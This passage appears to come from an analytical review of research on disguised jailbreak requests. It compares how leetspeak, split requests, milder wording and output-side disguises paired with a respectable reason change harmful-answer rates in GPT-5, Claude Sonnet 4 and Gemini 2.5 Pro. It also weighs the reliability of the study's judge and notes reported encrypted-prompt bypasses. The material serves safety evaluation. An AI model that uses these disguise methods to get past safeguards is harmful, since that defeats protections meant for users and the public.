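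Leetspeak did worse than asking plainly. It lowered the weighted rate from 7.4% to 6.6% with GPT-5, from 7.4% to 5.3% with Claude and from 21.4% to 14.8% with Gemini. Splitting the text had a similar effect, and only less direct wording raised the rate. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju believe that models now treat altered spelling as a sign that somebody is trying to get around them. Some replies support this. In one, Claude remarked on the attempt to split a request into parts, then refused it.

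The differences are small, though. The grading scale has three steps above refusal, so 81 replies can total at most 243 steps. GPT-5's total fell from about 18 steps for the plain requests to 16 for leetspeak, and one reply changing from leaking most of the information to refusing would account for the whole drop. Gemini's total fell from 52 to 36. When the researchers repeated a tenth of the requests ten times each, the grades for any one plain or leetspeak prompt stayed within one step of each other. Variation of that size could easily produce GPT-5's drop, but it is less likely to explain Gemini's.

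Misreading probably doesn't explain these results. The grading has no category for replies that misunderstood the request, and Maddula's tests showed that this can make a small model look better than it is. But GPT-5 read leetspeak well in the tests by Hou and colleagues, so it should have understood most of these requests. The safest conclusion is that leetspeak in the question no longer helps much against these three systems. The stronger claim, that it makes them more likely to refuse, is plausible for Gemini and uncertain for GPT-5.

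### What an outsider can infer from replies

The study's main finding, that defences on the answer are the weakest, would matter a great deal for disguised answers, but the design can't really establish it. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju acknowledge that the techniques aimed at the answer combined two methods, because they also gave a respectable reason for asking. Comparing the results with those for a respectable reason alone gives some idea of what the unusual format and milder vocabulary added. Full answers rose from 7% to 61% with GPT-5, from 3% to 24% with Claude, and only from 33% to 34% with Gemini. The comparison is rough because the reasons differed between the two groups.

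Even a large rise doesn't show that an output filter failed, because the researchers tested the models through the companies' public interfaces. There, a refusal can come from the model's training or from a separate filter, and a harmful answer can mean that a filter missed it or that there was none. The researchers call their four checkpoints "a useful abstraction" and don't claim that the systems contain four such parts.

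The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 probably describe mostly the model itself. Zhu and colleagues list only the three most capable of their five models as having Anthropic's classifiers, and Sonnet 4 isn't one of them. Those classifiers also screen for information about weapons of mass destruction, while most of the 81 requests were about topics such as hate speech, fraud and misinformation, and only four concerned violence and weapons. The figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cover the model together with any filters the companies ran behind the interface.

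The judge may also have graded some replies too low. It received the reply and the general category of harm, but not the request, which the researchers withheld to avoid biasing it. Like an output-only classifier, it may therefore have missed the meaning of replies that used milder vocabulary.

For the questions that the researchers had turned around, the judge could err in the other direction and count harmless answers as leaks. Suppose an inspector asks the service that bans baking advice how to tell whether a loaf has been in an oven. A sensible answer mentions crust and heat, and a judge told only that the topic is "baking" may call it a leak. Some of the 80% rates in the last row of the table could therefore come from reasonable answers to questions that people are allowed to ask.

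In a check of 100 replies, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with a human 91% of the time. It was also one of the three models tested, and it was rated the safest. That rating may be right, but a model judging its own replies could easily miss the same problems it missed when writing them.

### Better models or better safeguards

None of this evidence separates the effect of newer models from that of newer safeguards. Anthropic changed its classifiers along with its models, so its red-teaming results are weak evidence that the models themselves have become better at refusing disguised requests.

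The 2023 and 2026 results are hard to compare. Leetspeak seemed to help slightly against GPT-4 in the tests by Wei and colleagues and to hurt slightly against GPT-5, but each difference comes down to one or two replies. The two studies also used different requests and grading, and GPT-5 may have had filters that GPT-4 lacked.

Disguised requests may still work on some current systems. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers claim to have got past the safeguards of xAI's and Google's chatbots with encrypted text.

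Zhu and colleagues came closest to a repeated leetspeak test, using the same disguise on five Claude models. They found a clear trend in how well the models cope with leetspeak, but their questions were harmless, so the test did not measure refusals. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju measured refusals, but in only one model from each company. Neither study covers newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Neither study measured how often successive models comply when asked for a harmful answer in leetspeak, so the trend is not established for the case that matters most to an output filter.
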